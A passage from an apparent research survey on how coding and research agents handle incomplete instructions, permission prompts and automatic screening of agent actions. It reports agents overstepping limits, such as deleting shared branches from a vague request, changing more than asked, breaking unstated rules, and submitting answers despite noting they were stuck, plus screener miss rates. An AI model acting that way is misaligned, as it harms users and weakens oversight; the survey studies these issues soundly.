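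The benchmark doesn't test the problem that Nest owners had, because its simulated users never change their habits and the researchers revised any session that departed from a user's pattern. Every clarification in CAPA therefore still applies in later sessions. A real programmer might want z-scores for one project and a scale from 0 to 1 for the next, and an assistant that relied on memory would get the second project wrong.

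The scores also don't measure how often the models silently guessed wrong, because a first reply counts as unsuccessful whether the model asks a sensible question or submits the wrong program. In CAPA, hidden tests expose a wrong program, and the simulated user then continues the conversation. A real user may have no test that distinguishes the two kinds of normalization. The code would run and produce plausible numbers, and the user could miss the mistake as easily as a gene name that Excel had changed to a date.

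An assistant could show its guess by writing "using z-scores, as in your last two projects" before it starts. If the user replies that this is wrong, the assistant still has to find out whether to change only this project or also its record of what the user normally wants.

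## Permission prompts from Windows Vista to coding agents

A coding agent asks a clarifying question when it hasn't decided what the user means, for example whether "normalize" means z-scores or a scale from 0 to 1. Coding agents also use permission prompts, sometimes dozens of times a day, to ask whether they may run a particular command. By then the agent has already decided what to do, and the user can only allow it or refuse.

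When a user replies "z-scores", the agent learns what they want. When a user approves a permission prompt, the agent learns only that they didn't object to one action, and if they refuse, it can't tell whether they disliked the method or the aim. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, points out that agents normally look for another route after a refusal. That can feel like overreach to someone who objected to the aim.

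Permission prompts and clarifying questions both interrupt the user, and users can stop paying attention to either if it keeps appearing in the same form. The evidence on permission prompts is less useful for predicting how carefully people would answer clarifying questions, which usually can't all be dismissed with the same reply. But if the agent marks one option as recommended, users can accept it with no more thought than clicking yes.

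### User Account Control

Microsoft introduced User Account Control (UAC) with Windows Vista, which reached consumers in 2007. Ben Fathi wrote in *User Account Control* (2008) that about 75% of Windows machines had a single account with full administrative rights. Any program running in that account, including a virus, could change the whole system. Vista instead ran most programs with ordinary rights, even in an administrator's account. When a task needed administrative rights, such as installing software, turning off the firewall or opening the device manager, Windows switched to a protected display and asked the user to approve it. The protected display stopped malicious programs from imitating the prompt. Users without administrative rights had to enter an administrator's password.

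In Vista's first months, users met at least one prompt in 50% of their sessions (from logging on to logging off, up to a day). After the first major update, the share fell to 33%. Administrators on home computers approved 89% of prompts before the update and 91% after it. Fathi, the Microsoft vice president in charge of the core of Windows, worried that they were responding out of habit.

A high approval rate doesn't by itself show inattention. Someone who has just opened an installer has good reason to approve its prompt, and one user complained of having to confirm "what I just told the computer to do". A laboratory study gives better evidence. Only 13% of participants could give specific details about why they had seen a prompt, and some didn't remember seeing one.

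UAC had a clearer effect on programmers. At first, 775,312 applications and tasks produced prompts, but by August 2008 the number had fallen to 168,149, as developers rewrote software that had required administrative rights unnecessarily. Windows itself caused about 40% of all prompts. Downloading a program with Internet Explorer often produced two prompts in a row, one from the browser and one from UAC.

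Windows 7 let users choose among four levels, from a prompt for every system change to no prompts. Microsoft's *User Account Control (UAC)* says that, by default, Windows asked only when programs tried to make changes and no longer asked when users changed Windows settings themselves. A person who opens a control panel and changes a setting has already shown what they want. Microsoft's *Changes in User Account Control* adds that users could install updates and drivers from Windows Update without a prompt.

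Microsoft also rewrote the prompts, and 83% of participants in its tests could explain why the new versions appeared. Computerworld's *Windows 7 will nag users 29% less often, Microsoft claims* reported the company's estimate that users would see 29% fewer prompts overall. Neither figure shows whether users refused more of the changes they should have refused.

### Habituation

People respond less to something they see repeatedly, which psychologists call habituation. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) explain that the brain forms a model of a warning when a person first sees it and unconsciously compares later warnings with that model. If they match, the person pays less attention. The response recovers after a rest, but when the researchers scanned people's brains and tracked their eyes over five working days, the overnight recovery did not make up for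 the decline.

They then tested whether habituation changes what people do. For 15 weekdays, students downloaded and ranked three apps a day on their own phones. Before each download, they saw a list of the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told them not to install any app that requested one of four risky permissions, such as charging purchases to their credit card, and had used a quiz to check that they knew all four. The 102 students who took part for at least seven days saw 7,248 warnings, about five a day each, 2,695 of which included a risky permission.

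The students rejected 87% of the risky apps at the start and 64% after three weeks. The rate fell to 55% among students whose warnings always looked the same, but only to 76% among those whose warnings kept changing in appearance.

Since the students knew the rules, ignorance can't explain the decline. They may have learned that nothing bad happened when they installed a risky app, because the researchers had made sure the apps were safe. But both groups had the same chance to learn this, so it doesn't explain why changing the warnings' appearance helped. More than a third of the warnings were for risky apps, which gave students a better reason to keep reading than most people have with everyday prompts.

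Some people never notice a warning. For *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users and watched 25 others install apps on their own phones. At the time, Android listed an app's permissions on the last page before installation. The researchers asked participants to think aloud while installing a coupon app, then asked what was on the page they had just passed. Of the 24 who had installed apps before, four had looked at the permissions, ten knew about them but hadn't looked, and ten didn't know they existed.

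Three of the ten who knew about the permissions said they used to look at them but had stopped, which is consistent with habituation. One participant had gradually stopped worrying about apps that requested her location because so many did. Others had never noticed the list or didn't understand it, and showing it less often would not have helped them understand it. Only 3% of survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions allowed an app to do.

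### How often users approve and interrupt coding agents

Claude Code originally asked for permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from spring 2026, reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts. By August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%. Most of the commands were probably safe, so most of the prompts were unnecessary.

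Many users turned off the prompts altogether. In its February study, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and people who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with about 5% for new users.

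Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but a user who has turned off prompts can object to an action only by interrupting, and experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Another 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

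Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Requests for approval made up 11% of its stops. These counts don't measure whether it asked at the right moments.

OpenAI has published comparable figures for Codex, its coding agent. Codex works in a sandbox, an enclosed area where it can change certain files and run commands without reaching the rest of the computer or the network. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a snapshot of 10,000 actions within OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and the other 720 would have triggered a permission prompt. When a second agent reviewed the 720 instead of the user, it approved 713. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the seven refusals,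 and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

People don't say yes to every kind of request. According to *"Shhh...be Quiet!"* (2021), Chrome users rarely let websites send them notifications.

| Request | Share approved |
|---|---|
| Administrative rights in Windows Vista | 89% |
| Administrative rights after Vista's first major update | 91% |
| A single action by Claude Code, August 2026 | 97% |
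| A plan proposed by Claude Code, August 2026 | 61% |
| Website notifications in Chrome on Android | 21% |
| Website notifications in Chrome on a desktop computer | 10% |

Refusing a UAC or Claude Code prompt holds up something the user has started, while someone reading the news can refuse notifications and keep reading. People therefore seem to usually choose whichever answer lets them get back to what they were doing.

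Users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans. A plan resembles a clarifying question, because it describes the work in a way that lets users compare it with what they wanted. The rejection rate suggests that people do think about such requests. But users probably see far fewer plans than permission prompts, and they lose little by rejecting a plan before any work has begun.

### A dangerous command among routine ones

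A high approval rate is harmful if users also approve the rare dangerous action. Anthropic had an outside firm test this with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks without knowing what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

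The fall from 17% to 5% looks like habituation, although the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers. Habituation during the session can't explain why roughly five in six missed the command near the start. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had little to lose, and some may not have understood the command. People would probably take more care with their own projects, but they would also see prompts every day for months.

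Suppose that one command in 1,000 is dangerous and that each prompt takes five seconds. A user who catches every dangerous command spends 83 minutes on prompts for each one they stop, while a user who catches 13.6% of them spends more than ten hours.

### Asking less often

A sandbox removes prompts for everything the agent does inside it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure of an 84% reduction in prompts for Claude Code, and warns that the approach works only if somebody sets the boundary correctly. OpenAI's *Auto-review* advises users who see too many mundane requests to adjust the boundary first. A sandbox limits what an agent can reach but doesn't change how it interprets an instruction, so an agent told to clean up a folder inside the sandbox can still delete the wrong files.

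Users can also give standing permission for a kind of action. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a study of 16 people, 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to get rid of prompts, and only three read prompts carefully. Such permissions can be far broader than users realise. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of Codex users at OpenAI allowed every command beginning with "python", which covers almost anything a computer can do. *Options, Not Clicks* tested a tool that offered narrower choices, such as access to a single folder, and participants granted limited permissions 3.5 times as often as with ordinary prompts.

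Software could instead learn from past answers which prompts to skip. *Let the Agent Do It?* cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving. A system that treated such approval as a preference would repeat the Nest's mistake of taking a temporary adjustment for a lasting wish, but the mistake would affect access to files rather than the temperature.

Chrome made some of its prompts easier to ignore. When users seem very unlikely to agree to a request, the browser shows a small label beside the web address instead of a window. In *Don't Interrupt Me*, Harbach, Bilogrevic and colleagues (2024) describe an earlier trial with 40 million users in which quieter prompts cut unnecessary clicks by up to 30% and approvals by less than 5%. They also surveyed 13,100 people, 84% of whom rated the change at least moderately helpful. About half hadn't noticed the quieter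 prompt. Missing a website's request to send notifications does little harm, but an agent whose request goes unnoticed must either stop working or go ahead without an answer.

### Asking only about actions that are hard to reverse

An agent could ask permission only for actions that the user can't undo. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on Claude, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that took 500 actions in a day would interrupt its user about four times. The gaps between prompts would also give the user's attention some time to recover.

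This is a better rule than DWIM's, which didn't depend on whether the user could undo the change. It works only if the software can identify irreversible actions, and whether an action is irreversible often depends on something outside the command, such as whether a backup exists. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that uninformative prompts contributed to 31. One prompt showed a routine-looking command to run a setup script, but the script could have contained anything. In 80 cases, the user had chosen to approve every action automatically.

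*Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should show whether the user could recover from an action. A user could then approve changes to a file that has a saved copy and look more closely at the deletion of a file that has none. Where the software can't work out the effects, the prompt should show that they are unknown, though users would soon get used to that warning too if it appeared often.

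### Reviewing the work afterwards

Programmers already review each other's work through pull requests, sets of proposed changes that a colleague checks before they join the shared code. A user can likewise let an agent finish, run the tests and judge the result as a whole. If the work is wrong, the user can restore the earlier code from version control, which keeps past copies. Anthropic argues that rules requiring approval of every action would add friction without necessarily making agents safer. The company has a commercial interest in this view, but the experiment with paid testers supports it.

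Reviewing an agent's work afterwards can't undo an email it has already sent. Users can stop some mistakes by watching the agent as it works, but the longest turns in Claude Code lasted over 45 minutes by January 2026, and few people will watch closely for that long.

Reviewers can habituate as well. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) tracked reviewers of pull requests from coding agents. Approval rates rose over time by 9.1 percentage points among 241 reviewers of GitHub Copilot's work and by 3.8 points among 95 reviewers of Devin's. The effort reviewers put into comments suggested habituation more than learned trust in good work. However, among reviewers whose approval rate changed by at least five points, 35% became stricter. The paper recommends rotating reviewers and having someone else check long runs of approvals.

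### Automatic screening

In August 2026, Anthropic made automatic screening the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its plans. A separate model checks actions that could do harm, lets the safe ones through and blocks the rest. Claude then tries another way or asks the user. The screener blocked 89% of the commands in the experiment with paid testers, and its performance didn't drop as sessions got longer. The testers caught only six commands that the screener missed, so combining the two would have raised the total to just 89.6%.

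Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with screening. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

Screening does less well on the mistakes agents really make. In Anthropic's test, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. It wrongly blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions. OpenAI's reviewer caught 90.3% of invented cases of the same kind. Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating it as a guarantee of security.

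*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) objects that users often have to choose between constant prompts and an automatic reviewer they have little or no control over. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that screening is better than constant prompts. But in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), he says he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results and prefers to run agents without access to anything they could use to do serious harm. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

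In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the screener identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. It has to infer consent from the same few words that the agent misread. In one incident at the company, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code). The agent set about deleting branches from the shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. The screener is now supposed to block such a deletion because the request was vague and the branches might be impossible to recover. After a block, the agent would still have to find out which branches the user wanted to delete.

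## What coding and research agents do with incomplete instructions

Researchers usually test how agents handle incomplete instructions by removing details from complete ones and recording whether the agent asks for the missing details or guesses.

### How researchers make a task incomplete

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses SWE-Bench Verified, a standard benchmark for coding agents. It contains 500 problems reported in 12 open-source Python projects, with tests that check whether a fix works. GPT-4o condensed each report into a summary that kept the general idea but left out details an agent would need. The agents worked from the full report, the summary alone, or the summary with a chance to question a simulated user. GPT-4o also played the user, with access to the full report, the developers' discussion and a list of the files to change. It replied "I don't have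 that information" when asked about anything these didn't cover.

One summary described a method that failed when given bytes (raw data) in Python 3, although a related method accepted both text and bytes. The summary didn't name the failing method. Claude Sonnet 3.5 asked which method it was and what input made it fail. The simulated user named Header.fromstring and had no example to give, but said the input should contain complete header data as bytes. The first answer narrowed the search from a whole library to one function. The agent learned from the second what the repaired function had to accept, which was enough for it to write its own failing example and start work. Claude Sonnet 4 asked almost the same two questions.

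### Whether agents notice that something is missing

In that experiment, the researchers required the agents to ask questions. In another, they gave each agent either the full report or the summary and let it decide whether to ask. A neutral prompt told the agent to ask if anything was unclear, and a stronger one told the agent that its success depended on having all the details. The table shows how often each model asked.

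| Model | Summary, neutral prompt | Full report, neutral prompt | Summary, strong prompt | Full report, strong prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 8% | 82% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19% | 0% | 90% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3% | 0% | 34% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69% | 30% | 6% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% | 46% | 94% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Llama asked questions about as often with the full report as with the summary, so its questions did not indicate that information was missing. The stronger prompt made Claude Sonnet 3.5 ask in most of the cases where it should have, but also in a third of those where it didn't need to. The same prompt made DeepSeek ask less. When the prompt didn't mention questions, the models almost never asked any.

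The summaries were much shorter and vaguer than the full reports, so the models should have found it easy to tell them apart. But only questions in an agent's first three turns counted, so an agent that spent those turns reading the code and asked later would be recorded as having failed to notice that information was missing.

### Useful and useless questions

According to another summary, InheritDocstrings, code that copies documentation from one part of a program to another, overlooked "properties" because it checked only for functions. Llama asked whether anyone knew a workaround, and the user had no information. Claude Haiku 3.5 asked where InheritDocstrings was, which it could have found by searching the project for that name. DeepSeek asked what the code did and how it worked, although it could have read the code. Qwen asked whether "properties" meant the standard Python feature of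 that name, which it did.

The two Claude Sonnet models usually explored the code before asking, and asked only about what they couldn't find there. They averaged about four questions per task. Qwen averaged six but obtained only slightly more information by the researchers' measure. When the user told Qwen which files to change, it often searched for them anyway. When Claude Sonnet 4 asked questions, its average number of steps rose from 65 to 75.

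Pu and colleagues found that the most common fault in agents' questions was combining several questions into one. They also judged that GPT-5.2 asked for more clarification than it needed in 38% of the trials where it asked anything.

### How much the answers restore

When required to ask questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with full reports. The older Claude models reached up to 80%, DeepSeek 59% and Llama 54%. These percentages are higher than the share of lost performance that the answers restored, because the agents could already solve some problems from the summary alone.

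Edwards and Schuster (2026), in *Ask or Assume?*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on another incomplete version of SWE-Bench Verified. A single agent that could ask questions solved 61.2% of the tasks. Two agents working together, one that edited the code and one that looked for missing information, solved 69.4%. *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), an article about the study, reports 54.8% for an agent that couldn't ask and 70.4% for one with complete instructions.

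Incomplete instructions therefore lowered the agent's performance by 15.6 percentage points. The single agent that could ask questions reached 87% of full performance but regained only 6.4 of those points, or 41% of the loss. The pair of agents regained 14.6 points, or 94% of the loss.

The pair asked questions on 68.8% of tasks. It solved 76.9% of the rest, almost the same as the 77.6% for the agent that couldn't ask, so it seems to have skipped questions mainly where they would have made little difference. The pair also asked earlier, with 85% of its questions coming in the early and middle stages of the task. The single agent asked 44% of its questions late, when it had probably already settled on an approach. A separate detector may help because an agent that is busy writing code tends to work around missing information. But the second agent probably used extra computation, which could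 explain some of the improvement.

A revised version of *Ask or Assume?* extends the result to models whose weights anyone can download. One of them, Kimi K2.6, matched Claude by solving 69.4% of tasks as a pair of agents. On tasks where it asked questions, though, a user would have had to answer an average of 8.7, compared with 3.1 for Claude.

Giving an agent a tool for asking the user doesn't help if the agent doesn't use it. Pu and colleagues tested agents on MCP-Atlas, which requires combining various online tools, and on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of programming problems. They counted a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

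| Tasks and model | Attempts with a question | Solved without the tool | Solved with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 47% | 78% |
| MCP-Atlas, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39% | 71% |
| MCP-Atlas, GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42% | 74% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% | 79% | 79% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 | 81% | 69% | 91% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 often asked clarifying questions when using online tools but rarely when programming, where having a tool for asking them did not improve its results. GPT-5.2 asked often in both settings, and its results improved in both.

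### Gaps that appear during the work

Agents may be unable to see what is missing from their instructions until they have started. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, by Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), uses 300 programming and database tasks, and people wrote three to five gaps into each. One database task asks for the number of "quick pit stops" in motor races without defining "quick". Other tasks contain contradictions, such as a request for statistics about northern California that names schools in southern California.

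Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it could see just the instructions. A harness that allowed questions only before the work began would therefore miss most of these gaps.

The next table shows the share of tasks each model solved in at least one of three attempts, first with all the information and then with some information missing and a tool for asking about it.

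| Model | Database, all information | Database, could ask | Programming, all information | Programming, could ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 67% | 2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 67% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 85% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 69% | 9% |

These scores are low partly because an agent had to resolve every gap to pass. Suppose a task has four gaps and the agent has a 61% chance of asking about each, independently of the others. It has a 14% chance of asking about all four in a single attempt, and a 36% chance of doing so at least once in three attempts. The 36% is close to Opus's 39% on the database tasks. Strict scoring makes sense when one wrong number would spoil the result, but in other work a user might be glad to have three details out of four right.

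The agents sometimes failed even though they had noticed a problem. In 45% of one category of its failures, Opus wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. All the models found fewer than half the gaps in the programming tasks. Trinh and colleagues suggest that models have learned so much about normal programming practice that they fill a gap with the usual solution, even when it is wrong for the project.

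### Unclear targets and dangerous commands

In Horvitz's calculation, the more harm a mistake would do, the more sure a system should be of what the user wants before it acts without asking. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, tested whether coding agents do this. They wrote 69 maintenance tasks, such as deleting old branches or restarting a service, and worded each in 32 ways. The versions differed in how clearly they stated the aim, how precisely they identified the target, and whether a mistake would affect a contained test area or a shared live system. The agents could act without approval, and a program checked what they had changed.

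Agents asked more often as the target became less clear, for example when an exact name became "the old one". They didn't consistently ask more often as the aim became vaguer. Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 30% of runs when the aim was clear, 63% when it was fairly vague and 50% when it was vaguest. Greater danger had little effect. The same agent asked in 42% of the safer runs and 47% of the more dangerous ones. Across all five combinations of model and harness, agents acted in 65.5% of the safer runs and 64.0% of the more dangerous ones.

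Ji and colleagues suggest that an unclear target gives the agent an obvious question to ask. For example, it can list the branches that might be "the old one" and ask which to delete. A vague aim gives it less to ask about, and knowing that a command is dangerous doesn't show it which fact is missing. This may explain the pattern, but it doesn't make the agents' behaviour safe. If a command would affect a live system, it is worth asking whether the user meant that system, even if the instruction has only one reading.

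When the agents acted, they changed the wrong thing or more than the task required in 56% to 68% of runs, depending on the combination. The share of these runs in which they did exactly what the user wanted fell from 67.9% when the instruction named the target precisely to 8.6% when it was vaguest. Missing information can't explain every error, since agents that acted still went wrong about a third of the time when the instruction named the target. Two of the three models, Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini, were small, and larger models might have made fewer mistakes.

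### Incomplete goals and unstated rules

Huang and colleagues made goals, context and constraints in the agents' instructions unclear or left them out. The constraints were rules about what the agent could do, such as which data it must not open. The researchers counted a run as a success only if the agent finished the task and kept to all the original constraints, including any they had removed from the instruction. They ran five models in each of four harnesses, for 20,160 runs in all.

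The researchers in this study did not answer the agents' questions. They estimated how often the agents would have succeeded with answers, using the success rate of the same model and harness on the same task with complete instructions. If an agent succeeds in 70% of runs with complete instructions, each run with incomplete instructions in which it asked a question counts as 0.7 of a success. Runs without a question keep their actual result.

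| What was incomplete | Actual success | Estimated success with answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.5% | – |
| Goal, ambiguous | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal, missing | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context, ambiguous | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context, missing | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints, ambiguous | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Constraints, missing | 0.0% | 3.2% |

On average, answers to the agents' questions would have raised success by about 15 percentage points when the goal was incomplete, 8 when the context was, and 3 when the constraints were. The estimated gain for constraints is small because agents rarely asked questions when constraints were missing. None of those runs succeeded, so an estimated success rate of 3.2% with answers implies that agents asked a question in only about 4% of them. If they had asked every time, the same method would have put success at 76.5%.

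Agents have little reason to ask about a rule they have never heard of. They finished 77.5% of the tasks with missing constraints, slightly more than with complete instructions, but broke at least one rule in about 95% of all runs. An agent that doesn't know what to produce has to stop or guess, but one that doesn't know a database is off limits can open it and finish the job. Users can't rely on the agent to ask about such rules, so it is safer to state them at the start or have the harness enforce them.

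The method also assumes that the answer to any question an agent asked would have supplied all the missing information. A real answer might supply only part of it, so the method probably overestimates the gains from the questions the agents actually asked.

### The model or the harness

In Huang and colleagues' study, the rate of asking varied about twice as much between harnesses as between models. Most of the variation between harnesses came from NullClaw, whose agents asked in 26.6% of runs with incomplete instructions. The other three had rates between 8.5% and 10.7%, so without NullClaw the choice of harness would probably have mattered less than the choice of model.

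Ji and colleagues found that both the model and the harness affected how often agents asked questions. Haiku 4.5 asked in 38% of runs with OpenCode and 45% with Claude Code, while DeepSeek-V4 asked in under 2% with OpenCode. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 32% of runs with Codex, OpenAI's own harness, but only 11% with OpenCode, where it more often stopped after describing what it would do. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking a more obvious option, but they didn't test this by adding a question tool to OpenCode.

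### Stated assumptions and silent guesses

*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* tested three research agents on queries that lacked details. To find out what people leave out, the study collected 176 cases in which three junior researchers had rephrased a query after an unsatisfactory answer. The first version often lacked limits on the topic (45%), precise terms (37%) or preferences about the answer (33%). The study then removed the same kinds of detail from queries in three existing tests.

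The table shows how the agents responded in one of the tests, ResearchQA, when the queries included none of these details. The scores, from 0 to 1, measure how well the answers met the needs expressed in the original query.

| Agent | Asked | Stated an assumption | Did neither | Score, complete query | Score, incomplete query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% | 0.79 | 0.29 |
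| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% | 0.84 | 0.33 |

Agents stated assumptions more often in another test, DeepResearch Bench, where DR Tulu did so for 51% of these queries. Overall, though, agents most often guessed without saying so.

One complete query was about inhaled tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, for patients who bleed after a tonsillectomy. Without the mention of tonsils, DR Tulu wrote mostly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. In another case, replacing "sodium hydroxide" and "zeolite" with "a base" and "a mineral adsorbent" did no harm, because the agent discussed the original substances anyway.

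Missing details didn't make the agents' citations significantly less accurate. A user could therefore confirm that every source supports the text and still not realise that the report answers a different question.

Answers with stated assumptions usually lost more points than answers without them, probably because the agents stated assumptions mainly for the most unclear queries, where any guess was more likely to be wrong. The scores leave out the main benefit of stating an assumption, which is that the user can see it and correct it. Like Inform's bracketed line, an assumption stated at the top of a finished report comes too late to prevent a wrong answer, but it can keep the user from relying on that answer.

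A coding agent can do the same. In an example from *ClarEval* (2026), a test of how coding agents respond to unclear requests, the user wants to "organize" a list. GPT-5-Coder asked whether this meant sorting and, if so, in which order. CodeLlama-70B wrote code to sort the list by ID number in ascending order. *ClarEval* counts this as a failure, but CodeLlama-70B did state the order in its reply, so a user who wanted descending order could notice and change it before running the code. The same guess would be worse if an agent applied it to a live database and mentioned the order only afterwards. None of the studies of coding agents in this section measures how often users read such statements or correct them in time.

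### Newer models

Newer models notice gaps more often in some tests. With the neutral prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 asked questions on 56% of the incomplete tasks in *Ambig-SWE*, compared with 19% for Claude Sonnet 3.5. But a model that programs better doesn't necessarily handle incomplete instructions better. Of the five models in Huang and colleagues' study, the two GPT-5.6 models had the highest success rates with complete instructions and the lowest with incomplete ones. The order stayed the same after the researchers added the estimated benefit of the models' questions.

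*HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, May 2026) tested newer models on HiL-Bench with the harnesses that programmers normally use. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 solved only 3% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts, and Codex with GPT-5.5 solved 7%. Both harnesses have a built-in tool for asking the user questions, but the agents rarely used it. Some harnesses strongly discouraged or prevented questions once the agent had finished planning.

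Extra instructions and a second question tool raised success to 15% for Claude Code and 53% for Codex. Codex responded most to being told that it must ask or it would fail. Claude Code responded more to a rule against inferring answers from the existing code.

Instructions that forbid an agent to infer anything from the code suit HiL-Bench, where every task has several gaps that only the user can fill. In ordinary work, they would make the agent ask about naming conventions and other details it could look up. A fair test of these instructions would also include tasks with no missing information, as *Ambig-SWE* did.

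*CONTRA* (October 2026) found that agents often fail to ask necessary questions when the model is left to decide whether to ask. It tested four models, including GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its method gathers many possible questions, then drops those whose answers wouldn't change what the program does, which is close to Horvitz's test of whether a question is worth asking. With all four models, this method struck a better balance than the alternatives between missing necessary questions and asking needless ones.

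Newer models therefore seem to have improved without solving the problem, and their results still depend heavily on the prompt and the harness. None of these studies tested the strongest models available in December 2026, which may do better.

### Simulated users and artificial gaps

In all of these studies, software answered the agents' questions, immediately and without the annoyance a person might feel. A real user may be in a meeting, not know the answer, or answer carelessly, so the studies probably overstate how much asking questions helps, especially for agents that ask many.

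Pu and colleagues partly addressed this by telling Claude Sonnet 4.5 how available the user was. When told that the user was waiting to answer, it asked 266 questions in 300 runs and passed 25.6 percentage points more of the tasks' checkpoints than it did without questions. When told that the user was busy and that it should ask only to avoid an error, it asked 124 questions and gained 16.7 points. The 142 extra questions added only 8.9 points. However, the simulated user was just as quick and helpful when described as busy, so the test shows that agents can ration their questions but doesn't show what happens when a busy person answers them.

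A simulated user can also be less helpful than a real one. In HiL-Bench, the answering program replied "irrelevant question" unless the agent's question targeted one of the gaps on the program's list. A colleague who heard a nearly right question would probably work out what the agent needed and volunteer it.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues also found that real reports people had judged incomplete contained more code, error messages and steps for reproducing the fault than their summaries did. Some real reports were just as vague, including one that asked only for a way to print a certain mathematical function as plain text. Agents would probably lose less performance on typical incomplete reports than they did on the summaries. But they might also ask less often, because a report full of technical detail looks complete even when it lacks a fact the agent needs.

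Tests made by removing details from a complete instruction also have only one correct result, the one the original instruction described. Someone who asks a vague question might be happy with any of several answers. A person who asks about inhaled tranexamic acid without mentioning tonsils may well want to read about the lungs. These tests would count some reasonable choices as wrong guesses, which makes guessing look worse than it is.

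Finally, an agent can fill some gaps by itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 54.8% of Edwards and Schuster's incomplete tasks without asking anything, compared with 70.4% when it had complete instructions. Some of that success may have come from memory. Trinh and colleagues chose SWE-Bench Pro for their own programming tasks because, they said, leading models had memorised many SWE-Bench Verified problems. In *Ambig-SWE*, Qwen explored little of the code for one incomplete task about two-digit years, and solved it by recalling how standards documents treat them.

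Pu and colleagues ran agents several times on each incomplete task without letting them ask questions. If every run failed, they classified the missing detail as critical. If every run reached the same successful result, they concluded that agents could infer it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged almost one question per run when the detail was critical and the user was waiting and had time to answer, but only about one question every five runs when it could infer the detail and the user was busy. Even so, some of its questions were unnecessary.

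## Training models to ask, and written rules on when they should

How often an agent asks about an incomplete instruction depends on its prompt, its harness, and which replies its developer rewarded in training.

### Why rating single replies can discourage questions

In ordinary preference training, raters read a conversation and choose the better of two possible next replies. A program learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the model to produce replies that this program scores highly. The raters don't see how the conversation would have continued.

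Suppose a user asks a model to translate a letter into Portuguese. The model could produce a fluent translation into Brazilian Portuguese, or it could ask whether the letter is going to Brazil or Portugal. A rater might give the translation 8 out of 10 because it looks finished, and the question 4 because the user still has no translation.

Scoring the whole conversation can reverse this ranking. Suppose the right translation scores 10 points and the wrong one scores 4, because the user has to notice the problem and ask again. Asking first leads to the right translation but loses a point for the delay, so it scores 9. If 60% of people who make this request want Brazilian Portuguese, translating into it at once scores an average of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6, which is worse than asking. If 90% do, translating at once averages 9.4, which is better. The two options are equal when the model's guess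 is about 83% likely to be right.

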